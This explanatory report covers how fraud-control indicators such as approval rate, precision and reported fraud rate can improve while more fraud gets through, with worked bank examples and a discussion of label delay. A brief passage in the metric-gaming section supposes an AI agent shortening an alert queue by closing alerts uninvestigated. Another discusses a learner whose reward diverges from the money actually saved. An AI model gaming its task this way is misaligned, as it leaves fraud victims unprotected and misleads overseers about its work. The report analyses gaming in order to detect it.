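# Metric gaming by automated decision systems in financial fraud control, and how it is detected

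## How does an automated system approve payments and applications, and how is it measured?

Banks, lenders and payment firms use software that compares each payment or application with what the firm knows about past fraud, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to an employee. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) dates the use of machine-learning models for this work to the 1990s. Nobody can check millions of decisions a day, so managers and regulators judge the system by indicators such as the share of payments it approves or the amount of fraud that customers report. An indicator can improve while the fraud control behind it stays the same or gets worse, which is called metric gaming in this report. Metric gaming depends on where in the process the decisions are made and what each indicator counts.

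### A card payment

When a cardholder buys headphones for $180 from an online shop, the shop's payment system sends the amount and the card details to a processor, which passes them through the card network to the bank that issued the card (the issuer). The issuer approves or declines the payment and sends its response back through the network, as the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* explains.

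*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes five layers of fraud control at a card issuer, modelled on the system of an industrial partner. The first layer checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. The second applies blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. One such rule might refuse any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Neither layer uses a learned model. A payment that passes both goes through, and only then does the system add history to it, such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase. The third layer uses more hand-written rules to turn this history into a score. For example, a purchase on a different continent within an hour of the previous one might get 0.95. In the fourth layer, a statistical model trained on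 past payments of known outcome estimates the probability of fraud. In the fifth, investigators telephone the holders of the most suspicious cards, record each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and block the card if it was fraud.

In that design, the model scores the headphone payment after the shop has received approval, so the score can protect only later payments on the card. Other systems score a payment before approving it. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank whose model has 200 milliseconds to assess 87 features of each payment, and which blocks risky payments or queues them for an analyst. The bank handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which roughly 0.08%, or about 3,400, turn out to be fraudulent. Card networks also sell scores. Visa's *Risk Essentials* claims that its product evaluates more than 500 attributes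 in about a millisecond and gives the issuer a score to use in its own decision.

A model's score affects a payment only once someone has attached an action to it. *ARMS* (2020) describes a system in which a second set of rules takes the model's score and the payment data and returns accept, alert or decline. Several rules may fire at once and give contradictory results, so each has a priority. Staff can switch any rule on or off at any time. The threshold is the score above which the system blocks a payment or sends it to a person. If the headphones score 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50, the sale goes through. If staff lower the threshold to 0.25, the system stops the same payment, even though the model and the score haven't changed.

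Staff numbers limit how low the threshold can go. Shen and Kurshan report that when a fixed threshold produces more alerts than the specialists can handle, the bank drops the surplus or leaves it in a backlog, and that dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of capacity. Messages to customers' phones relieve some of the load. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, recent systems can bypass the investigators for payments with very high scores and ask the cardholder directly for confirmation.

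### A loan application

A loan application gives the lender more time and more information to check than a payment does. The applicant supplies a name, an address, an income, a bank account and usually an identity document, and the lender compares these with outside records and with data about the device that sent the form. Hard rules refuse some applications. For the rest, a fraud model estimates the chance that the identity or the stated income is false. Lenders usually have a separate model for credit risk, the chance that an honest borrower will fail to repay.

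Two thresholds suit this kind of decision better than one. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, writes the rule for a score S as follows:

- approve if S ≤ λ_L
- send to an analyst if λ_L < S < λ_H
- block if S ≥ λ_H

With a lower threshold λ_L of 0.10 and an upper threshold λ_H of 0.80, an application for $8,000 that scores 0.35 goes to an analyst, who may ask for a payslip or call the employer. The error rate for automatic approvals is the probability that an approved item is fraud, P(fraud | S ≤ λ_L), and the error rate for automatic blocks is the probability that a blocked item is legitimate, P(legitimate | S ≥ λ_H). Deng has the organisation set a separate limit for each rate, because the two errors cost different people different amounts. Raising λ_L speeds up lending and gives analysts less work, but it also increases the number of applications that no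 person reviews. The lender may not learn whether those borrowers were real until months later, a lag known as label delay.

### Monitoring after the payment

The fraud controls described so far try to stop a loss before or soon after it happens. Banks also run suspicious-activity monitoring, which searches completed payments for signs of crime, mainly money laundering but also fraud. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) makes a related distinction between actions that block a request and actions that follow it without blocking it. Suspicious-activity monitoring consists almost entirely of the second kind. It produces an alert, then a case if an investigator takes up the alert, and then perhaps a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the US Treasury.

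The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual shared by US federal bank examiners, describes the US rules under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). A bank must report, among other things, transactions totalling $5,000 or more that it suspects involve money laundering or other illegal activity. Many monitoring systems follow fixed rules, which can miss suspicious activity. In the manual's example, a filter that flags only more than $10,000 of cash in a day will overlook customers who keep each deposit slightly below that figure, a common way to avoid a bank's cash reports. Other systems, which the manual calls intelligent, adapt to an account's history or compare the account with similar ones.

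A bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, starting when it has reviewed the activity and judged it suspicious, not when the alert appears. Under the manual, the bank should carry out that review within a reasonable time, but there is no set deadline. Banks long understood the guidance to require a new review of the customer after a first report, to check for continuing activity. According to official answers from October 2025, published by the Federal Reserve, they do not need to conduct a separate review.

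Fraud detection and money-laundering monitoring also differ in how a bank learns whether its system was right. Victims of card fraud have a reason to complain, and their complaints alert the bank to fraud its system missed. Money laundering usually has no such victim among the bank's customers. The bank can also file a suspicious activity report without establishing that a crime took place, and the FFIEC manual calls the decision to file inherently subjective. A monitoring system's "hits" are therefore reports that the bank chose to file, while a fraud system's hits are payments that someone confirmed as fraud. Large banks often give the two jobs to separate departments, and the manual calls for ongoing communication between them.

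### The indicators, worked out on one case

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 payments in a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its system flags 5,000 payments; 700 of these are fraudulent and 4,300 are legitimate.

| Indicator | Formula | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | payments let through ÷ all payments | 995,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.5% |
| Detection rate by number | flagged frauds ÷ all frauds | 700 ÷ 1,000 = 70% |
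| Detection rate by value | money in flagged frauds ÷ money in all frauds | depends on the amounts |
| Precision | flagged frauds ÷ all flagged payments | 700 ÷ 5,000 = 14% |
| False-positive ratio | flagged legitimate payments ÷ flagged frauds | 4,300 ÷ 700 = about 6.1 |
| Missed fraud | all frauds − flagged frauds | 1,000 − 700 = 300 |
| Reported fraud rate | fraud counted under the applicable definition and time limit ÷ all payments | 3 basis points if all 300 missed frauds count |
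| AUC | chance that a random fraud scores above a random legitimate payment | not determined by these counts |

The approval rate in the table counts every flagged payment as stopped. If analysts later release the 4,300 legitimate ones, the final approval rate is 99.93%, and a bank can truthfully quote either number. The reported fraud rate is even less exact, because it depends on how many frauds customers report in time. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so 300 missed frauds in a million payments make a rate of 3 basis points. If customers report only 200 of them in time, the reported rate is 2 basis points, even though the bank still missed 300.

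Detection by value needs the amounts. If the 700 flagged frauds average $100 and the 300 missed ones $500, the system has caught $70,000 out of $220,000, or 32%, with the detection rate by number still at 70%. Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023), in *Value Detection Rate*, give the formula that the industry uses:

value detection rate = Σ(flag × amount × fraud) ÷ Σ(amount × fraud)

Here "flag" and "fraud" are 1 or 0 for each payment, and setting every amount to 1 turns the formula into the detection rate by number. A system that flags everything scores a perfect 1, so the rate is useful only alongside a limit on how much the system may flag. Choosing to measure by money or by number also affects which payments a bank checks first. A $2,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud has $200 at risk, while a $50 payment with a 90% chance has $45 at risk, so a bank that ranks by money at risk will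 check the $2,000 payment sooner. On two public datasets, Dervovic and colleagues found that ranking by money at risk captured more fraudulent value than ranking by probability.

Precision and the false-positive ratio carry the same information, since the ratio equals (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Both change with the share of payments that are fraudulent. FICO's *Defining what makes a “good” model* makes this point about the ratio, though FICO, a maker of scoring software, counts accounts instead of payments. If fraud in the base case halves to 500 while the system still catches 70% of it and still flags 0.43% of legitimate payments, precision drops to about 7.5% and the ratio doubles to about 12, even though the system is no worse than before. For the same reason, many published tests overstate precision. The test set in *SR-Fraud* (2026) is 5.04% fraud because it includes every fraud but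 only a sample of the legitimate payments. The paper cautions that this sampling changes precision but not the detection rate.

AUC, the area under a curve that plots detection against false alarms, measures how well the model ranks payments, regardless of the threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it describes what a bank experiences rather poorly. If the base case flags payments by score alone, the counts in the table fit any AUC between about 0.70 and 0.999, depending on how payments are ordered within the flagged and unflagged groups. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues object that AUC ignores how few alerts investigators can check in a day. They prefer precision among the k cards the team has time to check, divided by the highest precision possible. If 40 of 100 checked cards are fraudulent and only 50 fraudulent cards existed that day, the highest possible precision is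 0.5, so the precision of 0.4 becomes 0.8.

No single indicator describes a system, and recent tests show how widely indicators can differ. The model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reached a precision of 85.7% but missed 2,923 of 4,064 frauds, a detection rate of 28%. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same pipeline detected 26% of fraud when it could send 1% of traffic for review and 69% when it could send 20%. A production model for online shopping in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) became less precise as it caught more fraud. When it caught 80% of fraud value, 47% of the value it flagged was fraud, and when it caught 90%, that share fell to 30%.

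### Who wants which indicator to move

Sales managers want a higher approval rate, because every declined payment is lost business. Visa markets its score to issuers by promising both more approvals and less fraud, and cites an unnamed Latin American issuer that cut its false declines by 90%, but these are a vendor's claims. Customer service wants a lower false-positive ratio, because each false positive is an honest person whose card was refused. The operations department has a fixed number of investigators, so it wants fewer and more precise alerts. Investigators who see too many false alarms may begin to ignore other alerts. Compliance officers answer to the regulator and want a high detection rate, a low reported fraud rate and reports filed on time.

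These goals are all legitimate, but in a given month they can require different thresholds. The highest possible detection rate is also not always the right aim. FICO notes that some fraud costs more to stop than to absorb, once the effect on good customers is counted.

### Metric gaming

Metric gaming is any process, intended or not, that improves an indicator without improving what the indicator is meant to measure. In a fraud department, it is the form taken by Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

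Managers are one source of metric gaming, because they set thresholds, rules and definitions and can choose them for their effect on the numbers. According to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank recalibrated its money-laundering monitoring in 2021 under the heading "case load reduction", which lowered risk weights overall.

A model learns whatever its training signal rewards. Shen and Kurshan built a learner that picks a new alert threshold every hour, for a reward of (S − L) × H, where S is the money in confirmed fraud, L is the money in missed fraud and H is the hour of the day. They added H to stop the learner from using up the day's alert capacity in the morning. But if S and L are counted hour by hour, catching $100 of fraud in the 23rd hour gives a larger reward than catching $1,000 in the 2nd. Their paper reports lower fraud losses in simulation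 and no gaming, but the learner is trained only to increase the reward, which is not the same as the money saved. They also note that fraud among dropped alerts never gets a correct label, so a system trained on a live bank's records could count some of its misses as successes.

The remaining source is an AI agent, a program that can carry out steps by itself. An agent that has access to the alert queue and is told to shorten it could do so by closing alerts without investigating them.

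Gaming differs from ordinary errors, which every system makes, such as the 300 missed frauds in the base case. If the model deteriorates and misses 400, an honestly measured detection rate falls from 70% to 60%, and the bank can see the problem. Raising the threshold to inconvenience fewer customers is not gaming either, if the bank counts the extra fraud and accepts the cost. It becomes gaming when the bank presents the better approval rate as better fraud control, or when its counting method omits the extra fraud.

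## How can the indicators improve while more fraud gets through?

An indicator is useful only while it tracks what it is meant to measure, and it can stop doing so once people use it to guide their decisions.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how central banks in several countries tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The shorter version that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn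 Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities.

The popular form of Goodhart's law is about whether a measure is good, while the 1975 form is about a relationship between two quantities. The older wording is more useful in fraud control because a bank can check whether the relationship still holds. For example, if fewer complaints used to mean less fraud, the bank can check whether that is still true after it sets a target for complaints. This check is more pressing with software because, as Thomas and Uminsky point out, training a machine-learning model means adjusting it to improve a chosen measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

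### Why the relationship breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They call the goal G and the metric M, and imagine someone who cannot see G and so accepts every option with M above a cut-off.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus noise, so an option with a very high M probably has a high G but probably also had some luck. Suppose a bank tests twenty sets of blocking rules, each on its own sample of 1,000 past frauds, and every set would detect 70% of fraud in the long run. By chance alone, the best of the twenty will show about 72.7% on average. If the bank adopts that set and announces a gain of nearly three points, the rules will still detect only 70% of fraud in the long run. *Embedded Agency*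 (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, notes that this variant seems the easiest to beat, since a statistician can discount the winner's result in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant argue, in effect, that nobody can avoid it altogether, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes.

The gap between M and G can also be systematic. *How (Not) To Evaluate Fraud Models* (Zimmer, 2021) gives an example with AUC, the chance that a random fraud scores above a random legitimate item. Zimmer leads data science at SentiLink, which sells fraud models to lenders. In the example, 1% of applications are fraudulent, and a weak model places nine-tenths of the frauds in its top-scoring 5% of applications and scatters the rest below. One improvement moves those nine-tenths to the very top, so the lender can refuse them without refusing any honest applicants. AUC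 rises to about 0.95. Another improvement leaves them where they were and moves the remaining tenth into the band just below the top 5%. Only 2% of the applications in that band are fraudulent, which is too few for most lenders to act on. But AUC rises to about 0.97, so a team that chooses models by AUC would choose this less useful one.

The harm done by the error depends on how large the error can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, however, M and G can be negatively correlated among the options with the highest M, and choosing by the indicator then does harm. A fraud department can face both kinds of error. Chance variation in sampling moves a detection rate by a point or two, while a new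 definition that excludes half of all fraud moves the reported fraud rate further than most honest improvements could. If managers rank twenty proposals by their effect on that rate, the redefinition will probably rank first.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes an indicator beyond the range in which anyone had observed its relationship to the goal. A bank that flags 5,000 payments a month might release the 500 with the lowest fraud scores and find 10 frauds among them. Its managers assume the same rate will hold and expect that releasing 3,000 payments would let through 60 frauds. But the additional payments have higher scores, and 200 frauds get through. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because a simple rule that fitted the ordinary range failed outside it. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes past some point.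 For example, fewer alerts may improve each investigation until the queue is so short that the bank dismisses half its investigators.

In causal Goodhart, the person in charge changes something that links the goal to the metric, which breaks the link. For example, a bank may base its reported fraud rate on complaints from customers who have been defrauded. If it makes its complaint form harder to find, fewer customers complain and the reported rate falls, even though there is no less fraud. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe metric manipulation, in which someone changes the number directly. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. A bank employee who recodes a confirmed fraud as a billing dispute does much the same.

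Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. According to the paper, fraudsters probe such a system for holes and then keep their orders just below the line for investigation. Orders below that line pass unchecked, so the system's precision can look excellent while fraud shifts to those orders. FraudFox responds by learning more from orders near the line. It weights each order with a known outcome by βe^(−αD), where D is the order's distance from the line and α and β are settings that the designers tune. Merchants who lower their dispute ratio without stopping fraud are adapting to a rule in a similar way.

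The people gaming a metric may also be the institution's own employees. Manheim and Garrabrant call incentives that backfire the "cobra effect", after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Thomas and Uminsky cite a banking case that involved sales staff, not AI. Wells Fargo used sales of additional products to existing customers as a measure of long-term relationships and put intense pressure on employees to increase them. Employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without the customers' consent.

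### The base case with a higher threshold

These mechanisms often occur together, as three of them do when the base case is continued from May into June. June again has 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, but managers have raised the threshold, so the system flags 2,000 payments instead of 5,000. Of the flagged payments, 500 are fraudulent.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged | 5,000 | 2,000 |
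| Legitimate payments flagged | 4,300 | 1,500 |
| Approval rate | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 14% | 25% |
| False-positive ratio | 6.1 | 3 |
| Frauds in the official count | 180 | 150 |
| Reported fraud rate (basis points) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Missed fraud | 300 | 500 |
| True detection rate | 70% | 50% |

Precision rises almost automatically. The bank has stopped flagging 3,000 payments, of which 200, or 6.7%, are fraudulent. That share is below May's average of 14%, so the share among the payments still flagged is higher. Almost any model that ranks payments better than chance will produce the same improvement when its owner raises the threshold, so the improvement is not evidence that the change was wise.

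The reported fraud rate falls even though the bank misses more fraud. In May, all 300 missed frauds fall under the bank's definition and customers report 60% of them in time, which makes 180 reported frauds, or 1.8 basis points. By June, criminals have turned to authorised scams, in which they trick the victim into making the payment. Such a payment comes from the customer's own device with the right password, so it tends to look less suspicious than a theft. Of the 500 frauds the bank misses in June, 250 are authorised scams, which the bank's definition excludes because it covers only payments the customer did not authorise. Customers again report 60% of the other 250 in time, which makes 150 reported frauds, or 1.5 basis points.

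The higher threshold could not have lowered the rate by itself. If all 500 missed frauds fell under the definition, customers would report 60% of them, or 300, in time, and the rate would rise to 3 basis points, which would be hard to overlook. At that level of reporting, the rate falls only if more than 200 of the 500 are outside the definition. Even if the definition stayed the same, the rate would also fall if customers reported fewer than 36% of the missed frauds in time.

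The true detection rate would reveal the change, since it falls from 70% in May to 50% in June. But the bank can calculate it only if it knows about all the fraud it approved, and it rarely does, a problem known as selective labels. If the bank includes only the missed frauds that appear in its official count, the rate is 700 ÷ 880, or 79.5%, for May and 500 ÷ 650, or 76.9%, for June, a fall of less than three percentage points instead of 20.

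Thomas and Uminsky recommend that organisations use several metrics, partly because it is harder to game many at once. The June figures show a limit to that advice. Approval rate, precision, false-positive ratio and reported fraud rate all improve together, because the bank computes all four from what it flagged and what it agreed to count. A further indicator helps only if it draws on other information. Thomas and Uminsky describe such a check on waiting-time targets in English hospitals. According to official numbers, emergency departments saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said that this had happened.

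### Other routes to a better number

A bank can also improve its indicators without changing the threshold. The amounts in the following examples are invented, so they show that this is arithmetically possible but not how often banks do it.

The simplest way to raise a detection rate while losing more money is to count frauds instead of their value. Dervovic and colleagues note that a fraudster with access to an account may try several small payments before a large one. If a fraudster makes nine test payments of $2 and then one of $1,800, a system that stops only the nine tests has a detection rate of 90% by number and 1% by value. A fraud team that earns a bonus for each fraud it catches has an incentive to focus on the tests. If the rate is measured by value instead, a bank can raise it by concentrating on a few large payments while many customers lose $50 each. When Dervovic and colleagues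 ranked payments by money at risk in their experiments, they did not count the victims.

A bank can also lower its reported fraud rate by adding low-risk payments to the denominator. Suppose that in May the bank starts to include 500,000 transfers between its customers' own accounts, none of which is fraudulent. The 180 reported frauds are now spread over 1,500,000 payments, so the reported fraud rate falls from 1.8 to 1.2 basis points. The approval rate also rises, from 99.5% to nearly 99.7%, although the bank has stopped no additional fraud. The transfers are payments, so each published number can be accurate, and a reader will notice the change only if the bank publishes the counts along with the rate.

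Unlike payment firms, lenders can report less fraud by recording some of it as credit losses, because a fraudulent loan and an honest default can look the same in the accounts. In both, the borrower stops paying and the lender eventually writes off the debt (a charge-off). Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans and charges off 400, of which 40 went to invented or stolen identities. If staff record all 40 as fraud, the fraud rate is 0.4%. If they record 20 of them as ordinary credit losses, the fraud rate halves, while credit losses rise only from 360 to 380, an increase that few people would investigate for fraud. Zimmer notes that fraud makes up a small fraction of losses on most financial products and that credit losses are much harder to predict, which makes misclassified fraud easy to miss among them. A busy collections department that never asks whether the borrower existed will produce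 the same figures without any dishonesty.

An investigation team's indicators improve when alerts are closed automatically. If a rule closes 3,000 of 5,000 alerts unread, the backlog shrinks, the average alert closes sooner, and a larger share of the alerts that people read leads to a case. The effect on fraud depends on how much fraud the 3,000 alerts contained, which the bank no longer finds out. The practice is defensible if the bank counts the discarded fraud. The model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* discards payments it classifies as safe in several rounds before a final model scores the rest, and its published detection rate of 28% counts any fraud among the discarded payments as missed. Leaving those payments out of the calculation could only have kept the rate the same or raised it.

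Finally, an average can improve while one part of the business gets worse. Suppose the bank's payments consist of 900,000 card purchases and 100,000 instant transfers:

| | Reported frauds, May | Rate, May (basis points) | Reported frauds, June | Rate, June (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchases | 90 | 1.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Instant transfers | 90 | 9.0 | 105 | 10.5 |
| All payments | 180 | 1.8 | 150 | 1.5 |

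The total matches the worked example, but reported fraud on transfers has grown by a sixth. Real data can also show large differences between groups. The topological model caught 157 of the 300 frauds that belonged to organised rings (52%), but only about 26% of all other fraud, as calculated from its published totals. A bank that knew only the overall figure of 28% would badly underestimate its defences against rings.

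### When a higher threshold is the right choice

In June, 2,800 honest payments went through that the system would have flagged in May. That is a real benefit, and it can be worth some extra fraud. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: given the probability of each outcome, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a missed fraud, and p the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and approving it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal at the threshold

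t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this formula for computer-security alerts, where analysts face the same choice. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of payments with a score of 0.20 are fraudulent.

Butler and colleagues work the costs out for a shop. An order has a price v and a probability of fraud s. An honest sale earns a profit margin m, a fraudulent one loses a share d of the price, an investigation costs c, and a needless investigation costs a further f in lost goodwill. The shop should let the order pass if

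s < 1 − (v × d − c) ÷ (v × (m + d) + f)

With a margin of 10%, a loss of 90%, $3 for an investigation and $10 for goodwill, the threshold is 0.50 for a $20 order, 0.16 for a $180 order and 0.11 for a $2,000 order. It never drops below 0.10, however expensive the order. Butler and colleagues say it is wrong to multiply price by probability instead, because that would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay many honest buyers. This is a fair objection to ranking by money at risk when a bank looks only at the fraud it captures.

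The argument for flagging less is strongest when payments are very small. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, the median payment by an AI agent is $0.007. If a human review costs $1, running the detector over the test traffic costs $138 to protect $18 of payments, and $123 of that cost is review. The argument doesn't carry over to ordinary banking. With a median payment of $5, the cost falls to 22% of the money protected, and most of that cost comes from missed fraud instead of review.

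The result of the cost formula depends on its weights, and published weights differ so much that a manager who chooses them after seeing the results can justify nearly any threshold. *SecureBank* (2025) counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false positive, and describes this as an experimental assumption. The topological paper counts a false positive as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, because a wrongly refused customer may never come back, and attributes this weighting to industry benchmarks from the Merchant Risk Council. The break-even threshold is about 2% with the SecureBank weights and about 93% with the topological paper's. In the base case, the SecureBank weights give a cost of 19,300 units in May and 26,500 in June, which makes the higher threshold a mistake. The topological paper's weights give 56,200 in May and 20,000 in June, which makes it a clear improvement.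 But they also give a cost of only 1,000 for flagging nothing, which should make a bank doubt that they suit its business.

With weights that the bank has fixed beforehand, the condition for raising a threshold is

L × C_FP > F × C_FN

where L is the number of legitimate payments that the bank no longer flags and F is the number of additional frauds that it misses. F must include frauds that nobody reports and frauds outside the official definition, and C_FN must include losses that fall on customers. In the worked example L is 2,800 and F is 200, so the higher threshold is right only if a missed fraud costs less than 14 times as much as a false positive.

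If a false positive costs the bank $10 in staff time and lost business, and a missed fraud costs someone $200, the change saves the bank $28,000 but adds $40,000 in fraud losses, a net loss of $12,000. A smaller increase would have been sound, because the 500 lowest-scoring payments contained only 10 frauds. Releasing only those payments would have saved $4,900 and added $2,000 in fraud losses. Zimmer therefore focuses on marginal precision, the share of fraud among items at the cut-off. At these costs, savings equal fraud losses when that share is about 4.8%. It was 2% among the first 500 payments released and 7.6% among the other 2,500.

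Suppose the bank tests the condition using its official count. Reported frauds fell from 180 to 150, so F appears to be minus 30, and the condition holds whatever the costs are. The higher threshold seems to have saved $28,000 on false positives and $6,000 on fraud. A change like this is metric gaming rather than a sound trade-off if it meets the condition only because the count omits some of the fraud, and would not meet it with a fair estimate of all missed fraud.

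The bank may have no financial reason to correct the figure. If it refunds only the frauds in its official count, the $34,000 is a real gain in its own accounts, while the losses that customers bear rise from $24,000 to $70,000. Its managers could accurately report higher profits and a better approval rate, but the lower reported fraud rate would not be evidence that customers were safer.

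## Why do missed frauds stay out of the data?

The bank in the worked example could not see that June was worse than May because its labels were selective. In machine learning, a label is the known outcome of a past case, and a bank's own decisions largely determine which payments get one. The missing information depends on whether the bank blocked a payment, approved it, or raised an alert that nobody read.

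### Blocked payments

When a bank blocks a payment, no money moves, so there is no charge to dispute. A fraudster tries another card, while an honest customer may pay some other way and never tell the bank. Unless an employee contacts the customer, the bank doesn't learn which of them it blocked, so its false positives stay hidden.

The gap can be large. The eBay team behind *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* trained on data from February 2026 that held about 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked payments without any. (These numbers describe the training data. eBay may block a much smaller share of its traffic.)

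If a firm leaves blocked payments out of the training data, its next model learns only from the payments that earlier models let through. If it labels them all as fraud, the next model learns from legitimate payments mislabelled as fraud. Suppose the bank in the base case blocks all 5,000 flagged payments in May, checks none of them and records every one as fraud. From those records, it would calculate a precision of 100%, when the true figure is 14%, and a detection rate of 5,000 ÷ 5,180, or 96.5%, when the true figure is 70%.

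eBay's team used a newer model's scores in place of the missing labels. During training, the learner earns a reward for blocking one of these payments if the newer model scores it above a cut-off, which is 0.70 for the buyers with the lowest risk and 0.45 for those with the highest. The team then tested the learner against chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses after the customer disputes them. Blocked payments cannot produce chargebacks, so the test could not show whether the scores were right about them.

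### Approved payments

Fraud in an approved payment is discovered only if someone notices and reports it. Until then, the payment counts as legitimate. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their card statements. In May, customers in the worked example report 180 of the 300 missed frauds, so the other 120 enter the training data as legitimate payments.

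Missing reports can also make a detector seem less accurate than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding groups of fraudulent accounts on an online platform. At one setting, it flagged 385 users whom nobody had yet labelled as fraudsters, and an ordinary evaluation would have counted them all as false positives. The researchers picked 20 of them at random and looked them up about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. Because the sample is small, up to 14% of the 385 could still have been innocent at 95% confidence, but the missing label was clearly poor evidence of innocence.

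### Alerts that nobody investigates

An alert gets a label when an investigator reaches a conclusion about it. Suppose the team in the base case reads 3,500 of its 5,000 alerts and finds 600 frauds, and the 1,500 unread alerts contain the remaining 100. The bank can report a precision of 17% if it counts only the alerts that someone read, or 12% if its software closes the rest as "no fraud found". It cannot calculate the true figure of 14%. Closing unread alerts does more harm than leaving their outcome blank, because the next model will learn from 100 frauds labelled as legitimate.

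If nobody reads an alert about a card payment that went through, the cardholder may still complain. Money laundering rarely produces such complaints, and its labels are unreliable even when someone investigates. *AMLgentex* (2025), which simulates laundering data for research, describes how these labels go wrong. Investigators who see many false alarms may report a customer out of caution, and the bank rarely learns promptly, if at all, when a court convicts a customer. Laundering that the system misses, or that an investigator wrongly dismisses, goes into the data as legitimate activity. A model trained on these labels learns which customers the bank tends to report, who may not be the ones laundering money.

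### Label delay

Even when customers report fraud, the reports take time. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly fraud labels arrived for payments from April and May 2026 at Ant International, which runs payment services for digital wallets, shopping platforms and merchants. The table applies the paper's percentages to the 180 frauds that customers report in the base case.

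| Days after payment | Labels received at Ant | Reports in the base case | Reported fraud rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65.5% | 118 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 85.7% | 154 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 93.9% | 169 | 1.7 |
| 120 | 98.3% | 177 | 1.8 |

If a bank compares the fraud reported after 30 days for its latest month with the fraud reported after 120 days for an earlier month, it will see a fall of a third even when the actual amount of fraud hasn't changed. It can avoid this by comparing months after the same number of days. The percentages probably overstate how complete the labels were, because Han and colleagues could count only labels that had arrived by 26 October.

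Many studies assume a much shorter delay. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that 1% of cards were blocked within an hour of their first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days, which is the delay most earlier research uses. *SR-Fraud* withholds each week's outcomes from its system for two further weekly cycles and describes this as conservative. Ant was still missing a third of its labels after 30 days. Delays differ between businesses, but a test that reveals outcomes after two weeks gives a model more recent information than a firm like Ant would have.

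Delay can also affect comparisons between models. Ant tested three models on live payments from small and medium-sized merchants, assigning the payments to the models at random and counting the losses after 11 to 83 days. Some frauds had not yet surfaced, so the loss rates were too low for all three. The comparison is still fair unless one model misses more of the frauds that take longest to surface.

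*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". Banks also need time to check and install a new model. With both delays, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. A model that learns from rewards can go wrong in the same interval. If it receives its reward before fraud surfaces, it gets the same reward for approving a fraud as for approving an honest payment.

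### Fraud under another name

The delays at Ant cover only fraud that somebody eventually recorded as fraud. Some kinds of fraud are discovered much later or recorded as something else.

When a fraudster borrows under an invented identity, there is no real victim of identity theft to report it. The fraudster may repay small loans for months to earn a higher credit limit, then borrow as much as possible and disappear. If the lender records the loss as bad debt, its fraud model is trained to treat the application as genuine, and its credit-risk model is trained on the loss as if a real borrower had defaulted.

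Victims of authorised scams may take weeks to realise that an investment or an online relationship was false, and some are too embarrassed to report it. Even a reported scam may not be labelled as fraud. eBay's team, for example, trained and tested its models on chargebacks for unauthorised payments, so an authorised scam counts as legitimate no matter how soon the buyer complains.

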